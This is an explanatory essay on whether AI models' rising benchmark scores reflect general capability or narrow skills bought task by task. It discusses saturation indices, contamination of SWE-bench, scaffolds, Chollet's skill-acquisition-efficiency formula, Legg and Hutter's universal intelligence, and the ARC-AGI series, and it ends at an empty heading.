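# Does climbing one AI benchmark after another produce general capability or a collection of narrow skills?

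## Two explanations of rising benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks may be chemistry questions, math problems, or software bugs to fix. When a company releases a new language model, it usually publishes a table of benchmark scores, and the new model usually beats its predecessor on most of them, including benchmarks that have little in common. One explanation is that a single underlying ability is improving and raising all the scores. Another is that developers work to improve each domain separately, and do so in many domains at once. Published scores fit both explanations, but the two imply different results on tasks that no developer has prepared the model for.

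### How developers raise a score

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, summarizes the traditional method in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Researchers split their data into a training set and a test set, allow any technique on the training set, and rank models by their results on the test set. These rankings have guided the whole field. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that a 1987 speech benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed AI systems doing no better than plain statistical methods and helped make funding scarce for 25 years. In 2012, a neural network's win on ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, revived interest.

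SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, has 500 tasks, each from a real bug report in an open-source project. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and writes a change. Some of the hidden tests failed on the original code and must now pass, while others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

A developer can try to raise a model's score in several ways. The broadest is more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the web. Adding targeted data, such as worked solutions to programming problems, is narrower. Reinforcement learning can be narrower still. The model attempts a task many times, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the strategies that succeeded. The market in ready-made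 tasks for this training is growing, according to Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for the research organisation Epoch AI. Some tasks consist of a code repository with failing tests, much like those in SWE-bench Verified. Others consist of a copy of a spreadsheet program or of Airbnb's website. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000.

A better scaffold can also raise a score without any change to the model. A scaffold, which some sources call a harness, is the code, prompts, tools and memory around a model that make it an agent, able to run commands and edit files. Sources disagree about how much the scaffold matters. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching scaffolds changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) altered a scaffold to shorten old command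 output and interrupt repetitive loops. With very little working memory, the same model solved 72 of 169 tasks, up from 43, but the gap nearly closed when the model had plenty of working memory.

Most comparisons of scaffolds rest on single runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models with three scaffolds and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold altered a median of 13% of outcomes, and so did repeating a run. A few pairings of model and scaffold showed real effects, but in opposite directions. One scaffold trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. A good scaffold can apparently make up for a model's limited working space, but many of the smaller gains reported in the literature may be due to chance.

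### Saturation and the move to harder benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation with the index exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The standard error is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and close to 0 when it is large.

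Suppose the top five scores on a 500-task benchmark range from 81% down to 78%. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of tasks with its square root so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the comparison. This gives a standard error of about 12 points, an R of about 0.25 and an index of about 0.94, which falls in their highest category. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined had high or very high saturation. This count depends heavily on using the square root, however. With all 500 tasks in the formula, the same three-point gap gives an index of about 0.25. Only 18% of the 60 benchmarks stayed in the same category when the full number of tasks was used, although their order hardly changed. The index can also be high when the top models are all stuck at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation.

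A saturated benchmark is of little use for telling whether a new model is better than the last, so people move to a harder one. The result is a benchmark ladder, a series of benchmarks in which each takes over when the one before is nearly solved. Coding is a recent example. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months when OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting the benchmark. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro too, estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

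### Transfer and contamination

Transfer is improvement on tasks that played no part in training or selecting the system. Near transfer is improvement on similar tasks. For example, GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, says he is fairly sure that models with high scores on GPQA Diamond can answer other self-contained questions of the same kind. Far transfer is improvement in a different domain. As a possible example, models have improved at Epoch AI's set of puzzles from a game that it does not name. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) considers it unlikely that developers trained the models on that game. The puzzles resemble chess puzzles, though, so a sceptic could still argue that this is near transfer.

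Distinguishing transfer from repetition takes careful task design. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience with business tasks, spreads individual rules across its training tasks and recombines them in its test tasks. Training tasks that demonstrated the whole procedure would let an agent raise its score by reusing a template, and if the training tasks were unrelated to the test tasks, a flat score would show only that there was nothing to transfer.

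Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. OpenAI compares it to showing students the exam and its solutions beforehand. When OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, it used GPT-5 to question three other models about each task, and all three reproduced parts of some of the original fixes. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's ID number to reproduce part of a fix, including the line numbers.

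OpenAI examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and judged 59.4% of them so flawed that even the most capable model or person would find them extremely difficult or impossible. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, so a solver without prior knowledge of the tasks should score no higher than about 84%. Yet in Liu and Han's runs, which had no internet access, Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 93% of 492 tasks. Newer models may be better at guessing what a vague bug report requires, or they may have seen the tasks in training. OpenAI found signs that models do better on tasks they saw in training because they then have details that the report leaves out.

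Developers can search their training data for copies of benchmark questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items by exact wording, near-duplication and meaning. Such a search has trouble detecting what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* explains that a model may piece together the answer to a question that wasn't in its training data from similar ones that were, without having the broader ability the benchmark's makers meant to test.

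### The deep and contingent accounts

Burnham named the two explanations in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. In a "deep" world, one ability determines how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, and raising it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models can have many abilities, and each takes completely separate work. Scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities, so developers work on all of them.

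The history of AI has examples of both narrow skill and general capability. AlphaGo played the board game go better than any human but could do nothing else. By contrast, developers trained early large language models to predict the next word in fairly unfiltered web text, and the models overtook specialised programs on one language task after another.

Burnham thinks progress could continue in a contingent world, because he doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many kinds of task developers can add to the training data. But without transfer, developers would have to pay for every gain on every benchmark, whereas with a lot of transfer, many of those gains would come at no extra cost. Without transfer, models would therefore keep improving broadly only as long as the investment continued.

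### Two developers with the same scores

Imagine two companies, Alder and Birch, that each release three generations of a model and publish the same table, with scores in per cent.

| Benchmark | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Mathematics | 20 | 45 | 70 |
| Spreadsheets | 25 | 45 | 65 |

Alder has found a way to raise one shared ability, g, which equals 1, 2 and 3 in the three generations. Its coding score is 10 + 20g, its mathematics score is 25g − 5, and its spreadsheet score is 5 + 20g. Birch, which has found no such method, buys practice tasks for each benchmark at $1,000 each. Every 100 tasks add one point to that benchmark and nothing to the others. Between the first and third generations, Birch bought 13,000 tasks for $13 million and gained 130 points in total.

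A statistician with only the table could not tell the companies apart, because a single number per generation reproduces all nine scores exactly for either company. For Alder that number measures an ability, and for Birch it counts rounds of spending. Adding more benchmarks to the table would not help, provided that Birch knows about them and can afford to buy for them. In *Nobody is doing AI benchmarking right*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, someone who emphatically rejects the contingent reading of recent progress concedes that narrow scores alone cannot rule it out.

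Other observations could distinguish the two explanations. One is the score on a held-out benchmark, meaning one that played no part in training or selecting the models, such as a card game that neither company has heard of. Alder's three generations might score 20, 30 and 40 on it, while Birch's stay at 20. Another is how training on one domain alone affects scores in the others. If both companies give generation 3 more coding practice until its coding score reaches 80, Alder's g rises to 3.5, which puts mathematics at 82.5 and spreadsheets at 75, while Birch's model stays at 70 and 65. A further check is performance in use. An accountant who hands over the month-end books, with receipts missing and half the instructions scattered across old emails, should find each Alder model more helpful than the one before, while Birch's models improve only on the parts of the job that resemble the spreadsheet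 tasks it bought.

All of these are harder to carry out on real models. Burnham proposed finding an unusual, uncontaminated benchmark and checking whether its scores rise with the rest, but outsiders don't know what the developers trained on, so they can't say what counts as unusual. He has also suggested keeping two very different benchmarks hidden, one of temporary office work and one of video games, and checking whether models improve on both at the same time. He points out that a developer might still happen to have bought training tasks much like one of them. Hardt proposes training every model on the same practice material just before a test, so that earlier preparation for it matters less. Training on a single domain avoids guesswork about past data, but it requires control of the training run, which outsiders don't have for the leading companies' models.

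Alder and Birch mark the ends of a range. In the invented figures, ten extra points in coding bring Alder 12.5 points in mathematics and Birch none. A real model might gain three or four, and the gain could be large between coding and spreadsheets but close to zero between coding and drawing. Burnham thinks there is surely some generalisation across tasks, but he reads the relative weakness of Anthropic's coding-focused models in advanced mathematics as a modest sign that generalisation is limited. On the other side, Epoch AI reports that AI systems do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones on MirrorCode, a benchmark in which they rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. It is still unclear how far this extends to work that is hard to grade automatically.

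Where real systems fall on the range matters a great deal for agents that edit their own scaffolds, run each edited version on a set of coding tasks and keep the versions that score well. If the score reflects an ability that also goes into editing scaffolds, each improvement makes the agent better at finding the next one. If it reflects only skill at those particular tasks, the score can climb for many rounds while the agent gets no better at improving itself. Scores also vary by chance. Liu and Han calculate that with 45 tasks, a real difference of a dozen points between two scaffolds shows up only about half the time, so an agent that relies on a single short test will sometimes discard the better version of itself.

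## The argument that benchmarks measure skill and miss learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that AI benchmarks measure how well a system performs a task rather than its intelligence. He thinks intelligence is how efficiently a system learns tasks for which nobody has prepared it, which he calls skill-acquisition efficiency. Two systems with the same benchmark score may differ greatly in this efficiency, and if they do, one will need more practice than the other for the next benchmark.

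### How developers can buy skill

According to this argument, a developer with enough built-in knowledge or training data can reach a high score on a fixed task even with a system that learns slowly or not at all. A programmer can write the solution into the system, as in a noughts-and-crosses program that stores the right reply to every position. A developer can also supply so many examples that almost every test situation closely resembles one from training. The score alone is therefore no evidence of how well the system would acquire another skill.

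One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019. It had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years, using only a small part of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players far below champion level found within days reliable ways to beat it.

To make this a claim about intelligence, Chollet must also assume that the word refers to the process of learning rather than the skill it produces. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that skill-acquisition efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole concept reduces to it. The argument about benchmarks doesn't depend on this question, because it requires only that the ability to learn matters and that a score can hide its absence.

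### Degrees of generalization

Chollet ranks systems by how far a new situation can depart from what they were built or trained for. A noughts-and-crosses program written to handle every possible position doesn't generalize at all, because it never meets a new situation. An image classifier trained on many photographs of cats and dogs can sort new ones, which Chollet calls local generalization. Broad generalization covers a category of related tasks, including situations the makers did not foresee. A household robot would have it if it could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalization is the ability to handle new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and Chollet's example is human beings.

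He also distinguishes what is new to the system from what is new to its developer. A chess program may play well in a position it has never encountered because a programmer foresaw that type of position, in which case the programmer did much of the generalizing. The same can happen between two benchmarks. If a company sees its model fail on the new one, works out what is missing and buys suitable training tasks, the company has adapted, and the model may have contributed little.

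### The formula

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks, with respect to priors, experience and generalization difficulty. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is:

I = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

The scope is the set of tasks on which someone wants to compare systems. For each task, θ is the skill level that counts as sufficient, such as 90% correct, and ω is the value the evaluator places on reaching it. A curriculum, C, is the full sequence of situations, responses and feedback in the system's training. The sum covers every curriculum that brings the system to θ, weighted by its probability p(C), so a system that learns only under rare, ideal teaching gets little credit.

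The remaining terms measure information about a solution, in bits. Let S be the shortest program that reaches θ on the task, and let H(S) be its length. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S given X, which is roughly how much of the solution is missing from X.

Priors, P, are the share of the solution that the system holds before training starts:

P = [H(S) − H(S | system at start)] / H(S)

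Experience, E, is the relevant new information available to a system during training. At each step, Chollet calculates how much the latest data could reduce the information the system still lacks, H(S | system) − H(S | system, data). He adds up these amounts and divides the total by H(S). Irrelevant data add nothing, and neither does repeating something the system has already learned. But if the system failed to learn it the first time, the repetition counts again, so E can be far above 1 for a slow learner.

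Generalization difficulty, GD, is the share of the solution that someone would still lack after finding the simplest way to fit the training data. If B is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, then:

GD = H(S | B, system at start) / H(S)

GD is near 0 when fitting the training data practically gives the solution to the test, and near 1 when the test requires a quite different solution. The fraction GD / (P + E) compares how far the system had to go beyond its training with how much relevant information it received.

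### Four systems that score 90%

In this invented example, a task has a solution of 1,000 bits, and four systems each score 90% on it. To keep the arithmetic simple, ω is 1 and each system has a single curriculum with probability 1.

| System | P | E | GD | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from 10 examples | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Learns slowly from 10 million examples | 0.2 | 80 | 0.05 | 0.00056 |
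| Learns quickly from the same 10 million | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Has the solution written in | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first system starts with 200 relevant bits. Each of its 10 examples contains 80 bits that the system lacks, and it absorbs them all, so E is 800/1,000. A crude program can easily fit ten examples while leaving 600 bits of the solution unexplained. The result is 0.9 × 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.54.

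The second system sees 10 million examples, which cover the task so densely that a program fitting them all is only 50 bits short of the solution. It learns so little from each example that the same information keeps counting as new. The examples average 0.008 bits each, for a total of 80,000 bits, or an E of 80. The result is 0.9 × 0.05 / 80.2, about 960 times lower than for the first system. The ratio is far smaller than a million because the formula uses the amount of information, not the number of examples.

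The third system learns everything the first time it sees it, yet its result is 12 times lower than the first system's, only because its training data left so little to work out. A full evaluation would also include the 10-example curriculum, and if the third system could learn from that too, it would regain the lost credit. A developer who publishes a score after one enormous training run hasn't tried the short curriculum, so nobody can tell from the score whether the system is like the second or the third.

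### What follows for a benchmark ladder

The hand-written program scores high but can't learn, which proves that a high score doesn't entail an ability to learn. But showing that a developer can get a high score without building a system that learns doesn't show that any particular developer did, or that climbing from benchmark to benchmark fails to produce learning ability. The argument shows only that the contingent account is possible.

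If the argument holds, a top score on one benchmark doesn't guarantee that the next will take less practice. A company like the invented Birch would need just as much practice for each new benchmark. If working through benchmarks did build learning ability, each new one should take less. Suppose three generations of a model need 10,000, 3,000 and 500 practice tasks to reach 70% on new benchmarks of equal difficulty. That decline would be a better sign of learning ability than the three scores of 70%, provided that the later models didn't simply start with more relevant knowledge.

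Among current models, the one that reaches the highest skill is not necessarily the one that learns fastest. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) relates agents' performance at chess, Go and Hex to the cumulative cost of learning, and estimates the cost at which each agent has made 90% of its eventual improvement. Claude Fable 5 reached the highest fitted performance, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest estimated efficiency. GPT-5.6 Sol also started below Claude Opus 4.8 and finished above it, so their starting scores would have wrongly predicted which finished higher. The efficiency estimates are less certain than the performance levels because they depend on model providers' prices and on the assumed shape of the learning curve. GPT-5.5 was still improving when its runs ended, so it has no firm efficiency estimate, and five other models showed no reliable improvement.

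### Performance across all environments

An earlier definition takes the opposite approach and measures performance, but over an immense range of tasks. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which may be a game, a puzzle or anything else that gives rewards and that a computer could simulate. The sum covers every such environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment, which is at most 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million.

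This definition also gives low values to narrowly skilled agents. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, would get a very low value because it can only play chess. A very simple agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards would get a higher value, since it can exploit easy patterns in many environments. Fast learners also get higher values, because rewards count while an agent is still discovering how each environment works.

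Legg and Hutter disagree with Chollet most clearly about a gigantic look-up table of precomputed answers. They say they "do not care" whether an agent performs well through a clever algorithm or through such a table. They add that nobody would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Chollet's formula treats the table's contents as priors and gives a score of zero to a table that already holds the full solution. The rat example is a weaker objection to Chollet than it looks, because it concerns brain size and his formula deals with how much information a system needs.

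### Who chooses the tasks

Chollet's average covers a scope of tasks that someone has to choose, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system scores 0.5 on puzzles and 0.1 on office tasks, while another scores 0.2 and 0.3. The first leads by 0.30 to 0.25 if half the tasks are puzzles, but the second leads by 0.275 to 0.20 if only a quarter are.

Chollet accepts that intelligence is always relative to a scope. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats any other when every possible problem counts equally. He argues that human intelligence is specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. He therefore proposes stating the scope openly and choosing one that resembles the range of human tasks.

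In reply to the theorem, Legg and Hutter point out that their measure gives simple environments more weight. They justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter concede that which of two agents scores higher can depend on the choice of reference machine, the basic computer on which they measure program length. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. So their measure of "universal" intelligence also depends on a choice of weights, and that choice is harder to inspect than a list of tasks.

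In practice, a human-like scope can shrink to the tasks someone has turned into a test. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Chollet's definition risks being tied so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the test measures aptitude for those puzzles. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, adds that it is unclear which kind of learning to test, that the definition assumes a constant rate of learning, and that it takes humans as the standard. These criticisms count against any single ranking of systems by intelligence, but they do not make it valid to infer learning ability from a score, because under Chollet's definition the hand-written program gets zero for its task whichever other tasks are in the scope.

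### Whether skill is enough

Someone who wants software fixed may not care how the fixer learned to do it. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes a language model with frozen parameters and no randomness. The model can't learn, but it answers every problem of a certain kind correctly. By the paper's definition, it is intelligent within its domain, and Chollet's measure assesses a separate dimension.

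Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, go further and recommend that evaluators stop trying to measure intelligence and instead measure generality, which they define as a model's expected performance over the whole distribution of tasks that matter. They compared several models' scores on ARC-AGI, the puzzles Chollet designed to test his idea of intelligence, with their standing on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The trends differed considerably, and ARC-AGI scores also poorly predicted performance on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. These results are stronger evidence against ARC-AGI as a predictor of usefulness than against learning ability itself, which the puzzles may measure badly.

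OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a more striking case. GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks, and had beaten the game Pokémon FireRed, but it did poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. Evidently, a model can score low on learning new games efficiently and still do very valuable work.

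Chollet and his colleagues concede much of this in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). They expect AI agents to transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. They say current reasoning models can automate work in any domain where the model has enough knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. They deny only that this is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they define as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A buyer with a stable, well-covered task can ignore the distinction, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how the same model will do on a task that no developer has covered.

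### Measuring priors and experience

No one can calculate Chollet's formula for a real system. No general method can find the shortest program that solves a task, so H is uncomputable, as is Legg and Hutter's K. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the universal measure can be computed only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. For a model trained on much of the internet, even a rough estimate of P would require knowing which parts of the training data are relevant to the task.

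Chollet's tests try to avoid this problem by keeping the relevant priors small and equal. The ARC-AGI puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide, and they leave out language and cultural symbols. This approach works only while models have not been trained on similar puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt showed grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. The model still matched the numbers to the colours ARC-AGI uses in its reasoning, which suggests that ARC-AGI data were well represented in its training.

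Experience also has to be measured indirectly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes intelligence as the rate at which a player converts information from the environment into behaviour. The benchmark estimates this by counting the actions a player takes to finish each level and comparing the count with a human baseline. Only the first attempt at a game counts, since a second would partly test memory. Private reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions, so a model that thinks for hours before every move can look as efficient as one that finds the answer immediately.

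The count also depends on the scaffold. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score without changing the model's weights. It changed two settings, one that retained the model's earlier reasoning and one that condensed long histories. Financial cost could also serve as a stand-in, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that systems with similar accuracy on ARC-AGI differ in cost efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. But a price includes hardware and profit margins, and a cheap system may have had a lot of relevant training. These measures are useful for comparing systems under the same conditions, but none of them gives the P or E that the formula requires.

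### Covering everything, or learning to learn

If developers could train models on nearly every task, learning ability might hardly matter. In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel similarly argued to Chollet that, with enough scale, interpolation between known cases could lead to general intelligence. Chollet replied that nobody can train a model on everything it will encounter, because the world keeps changing.

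Dense coverage has become much easier to produce since then. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a loop in which a model invents new puzzles, solves them, checks the answers and trains on the successful reasoning. The loop can produce millions of puzzles, enough to reduce or remove the need to adapt during the test. Chollet and his colleagues believe this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it. They answer the wider objection by arguing that most domains lack an easy and exact way to check answers, and that collecting the knowledge and building the checkers is expensive.

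The number of possible skill combinations also limits how much a developer can achieve by training a model task by task. Suppose that each real task combines 3 of 1,000 basic skills. There are about 166 million such combinations, so a developer with a million training tasks can cover at most 0.6% of them. A model that handled the rest would be recombining what it knew to do tasks that nobody had prepared it for. The more a model does this, the less accurate it is to say that its skill came from training on each task separately.

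Training on many tasks may even teach a system how to learn. Dhar and colleagues extend older results on multitask learning, in which a system trains on several tasks together. They find that with n tasks, the bound on the gap between the system's training error and its true error shrinks by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks make the bound about 10 times tighter. The theorem assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so it supports transfer only to tasks of a familiar kind.

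Chollet's formula can account for learning to learn. Knowing a task's solution raises P, the system's prior knowledge of that task. A general method of learning barely changes P because it contains little about any particular solution, but it lowers E, the experience the system needs, by letting it learn more from each example. If training on a series of benchmarks produced such a method, the formula would yield a higher value on new tasks.

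Chollet and his colleagues report that this has happened, at least in part. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, models that answer without extended reasoning still did poorly on the first version of ARC-AGI in March 2026, while reasoning models showed a real ability to adapt to new puzzles. The paper attributes this ability to a new technique, reasoning at the time of the test, and adds that it remains tied to domains the model already knows. It also reports that the best systems scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 that month. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with a special test set-up, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. The 2019 argument gives no way to tell how much of that rise came from better learning and how much from practice on similar games.

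## Tests built from unfamiliar tasks

Researchers can try to distinguish a model's ability to learn from the effects of practice by giving it tasks that its developers probably did not train it on. These range from slightly new tasks, such as fresh arithmetic problems at a familiar level, to games with invented rules and no instructions. As tasks become less familiar, performance should drop much more for a model that has only separately trained skills than for one that learns well.

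### New versions of familiar tasks

GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, and copies of its questions spread across the web. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new problems of similar difficulty, called GSM1k, and kept them private. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, a sign that they had partly memorised the old ones. The leading models of the time scored almost as well on the new problems, so they could evidently do school arithmetic in general. But the two sets were so similar that doing well on both is a very modest form of transfer.

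In the video game Slay the Spire, the player climbs a tower, fights monsters and builds a deck of cards. The map, enemies and available cards change with each attempt, so a model can't win by repeating a memorised series of moves. It can still draw on a lot of written advice, because the game is popular. Epoch AI tests models on the game and its sequel in a benchmark called SpireClimb. Ou and Chen (2026) report in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* that frontier models win more than 90% of attempts at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to beat the game, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

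Practice on this one game can take a system much further. *Amber Eye*, by the pseudonymous developer 8e9f, describes a program that started with almost no knowledge of Slay the Spire and played about 13.8 million games in a month on a desktop computer. It then won 90 of 100 attempts with one character at the highest difficulty. The conditions may differ from Epoch AI's, so the two win rates aren't exactly comparable. Still, Amber Eye can only play Slay the Spire, while the language models that win up to 20% of their games can also write software and prove theorems. If their developers did not train them on the game, even that lower win rate requires a good deal of transfer from other tasks.

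Programming allows a more controlled comparison, because researchers can set the same task in a common language or a rare one. Epoch AI built its program-rebuilding benchmark, MirrorCode, to find the limits of autonomous coding, working with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). If models had learned each language separately, their scores should drop sharply in rare languages, which offer much less code to learn from. Epoch AI found nearly equal scores, which is good evidence of transfer between programming languages. It is little evidence of transfer to tasks outside programming, since the logic of a program stays much the same in any language.

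Models have also improved on Epoch AI's puzzles from an unnamed game. These puzzles are a stricter test, because a developer can't buy practice for a game it can't identify. But because the game is secret, outsiders can't judge how closely the puzzles resemble chess puzzles, so they can't say how far any skill had to transfer.

### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Chollet's own series of benchmarks consists entirely of tasks meant to be unfamiliar. Each task in ARC-AGI-1, which he released in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorising the answer to one doesn't help with another. Grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and 10 colours, and people need about 30 seconds per task.

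Progress was slow at first. The best of 913 teams in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private test tasks, with a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations until one fitted the examples. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, such programs dominated for another three years. In 2024 a competition entry reached 53.5% through test-time training, in which a model briefly trains on the examples in the test task before answering. That December, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length, scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's cost limit and 87.5% with far more computing power.

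ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It uses the same grids, but the rules involve several steps, and people need about five minutes per task. ARC Prize estimated that the version of o3 that had scored 75.7% on the first benchmark would score about 4% on the second. In that year's competition, which restricted computing power, a team from NVIDIA won with 24%, using a small model and large amounts of computer-generated training data. Commercial models soon did much better. Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, but a month later the same model scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3.

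| Step | Model | Older benchmark | Newer benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 75.7% | about 4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1% | 0.4% |

Chollet and his colleagues suspect that mass practice accounts for some of the rise in scores on the first two versions, partly because of the colours in Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning. The way the tasks were divided made such practice effective. ARC-AGI-2 had roughly ten public tasks for every private one. If the public and private tasks are very similar, a developer who trains a model on millions of variations of the public tasks will cover tasks much like most of the private ones, without ever seeing those.

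Practice can't fully explain the reasoning models' results, though, because models without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 more than six years after its public tasks appeared on the web. The reasoning models also needed the ability to try a rule, reject it if it failed on one of the examples and look for another.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and has up to five keys, an undo command and the option of clicking on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the keys do, what the objects on the screen are and what counts as winning. The first level is deliberately easy, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't matter.

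The designers tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the set. To check this, they asked whether a single program could solve two games and be at most half as long as two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar. They also tested every level with random play and generally rejected those it solved more than once in 10,000 attempts, although they tolerated lucky wins on the first level.

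Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that an average person can finish all of them.

The score depends on how many actions a model needs. For each level, with h as the human baseline and a as the model's number of actions:

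level score = (h / a)²

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who finished the level. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A cap slightly above 100% prevents a lucky shortcut on one level from making up for failures on others. Within a game, each level's weight equals its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. The final score is the average over all games.

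Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each. A model finishes the first level in 10 actions, the second in 20 and the third in 50, and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.04, 0 and 0. The weights add up to 15, so the game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.04) / 15, or 10.8%. The model would get 60% if it were scored only on the share of levels it finished.

At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. A model that finished only the easy first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as the human baseline, would score 6.7%. So these models either failed most first levels or used far more actions on them than the human baseline.

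A much simpler program had done better in a preview competition in 2025. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, using a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture so that the program could try those first. The games were not the ones used at launch, and the program found winning moves mostly by trial and error. Still, its result shows that a low score for a language model didn't mean a task was beyond all existing software.

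### What the scaffold contributes

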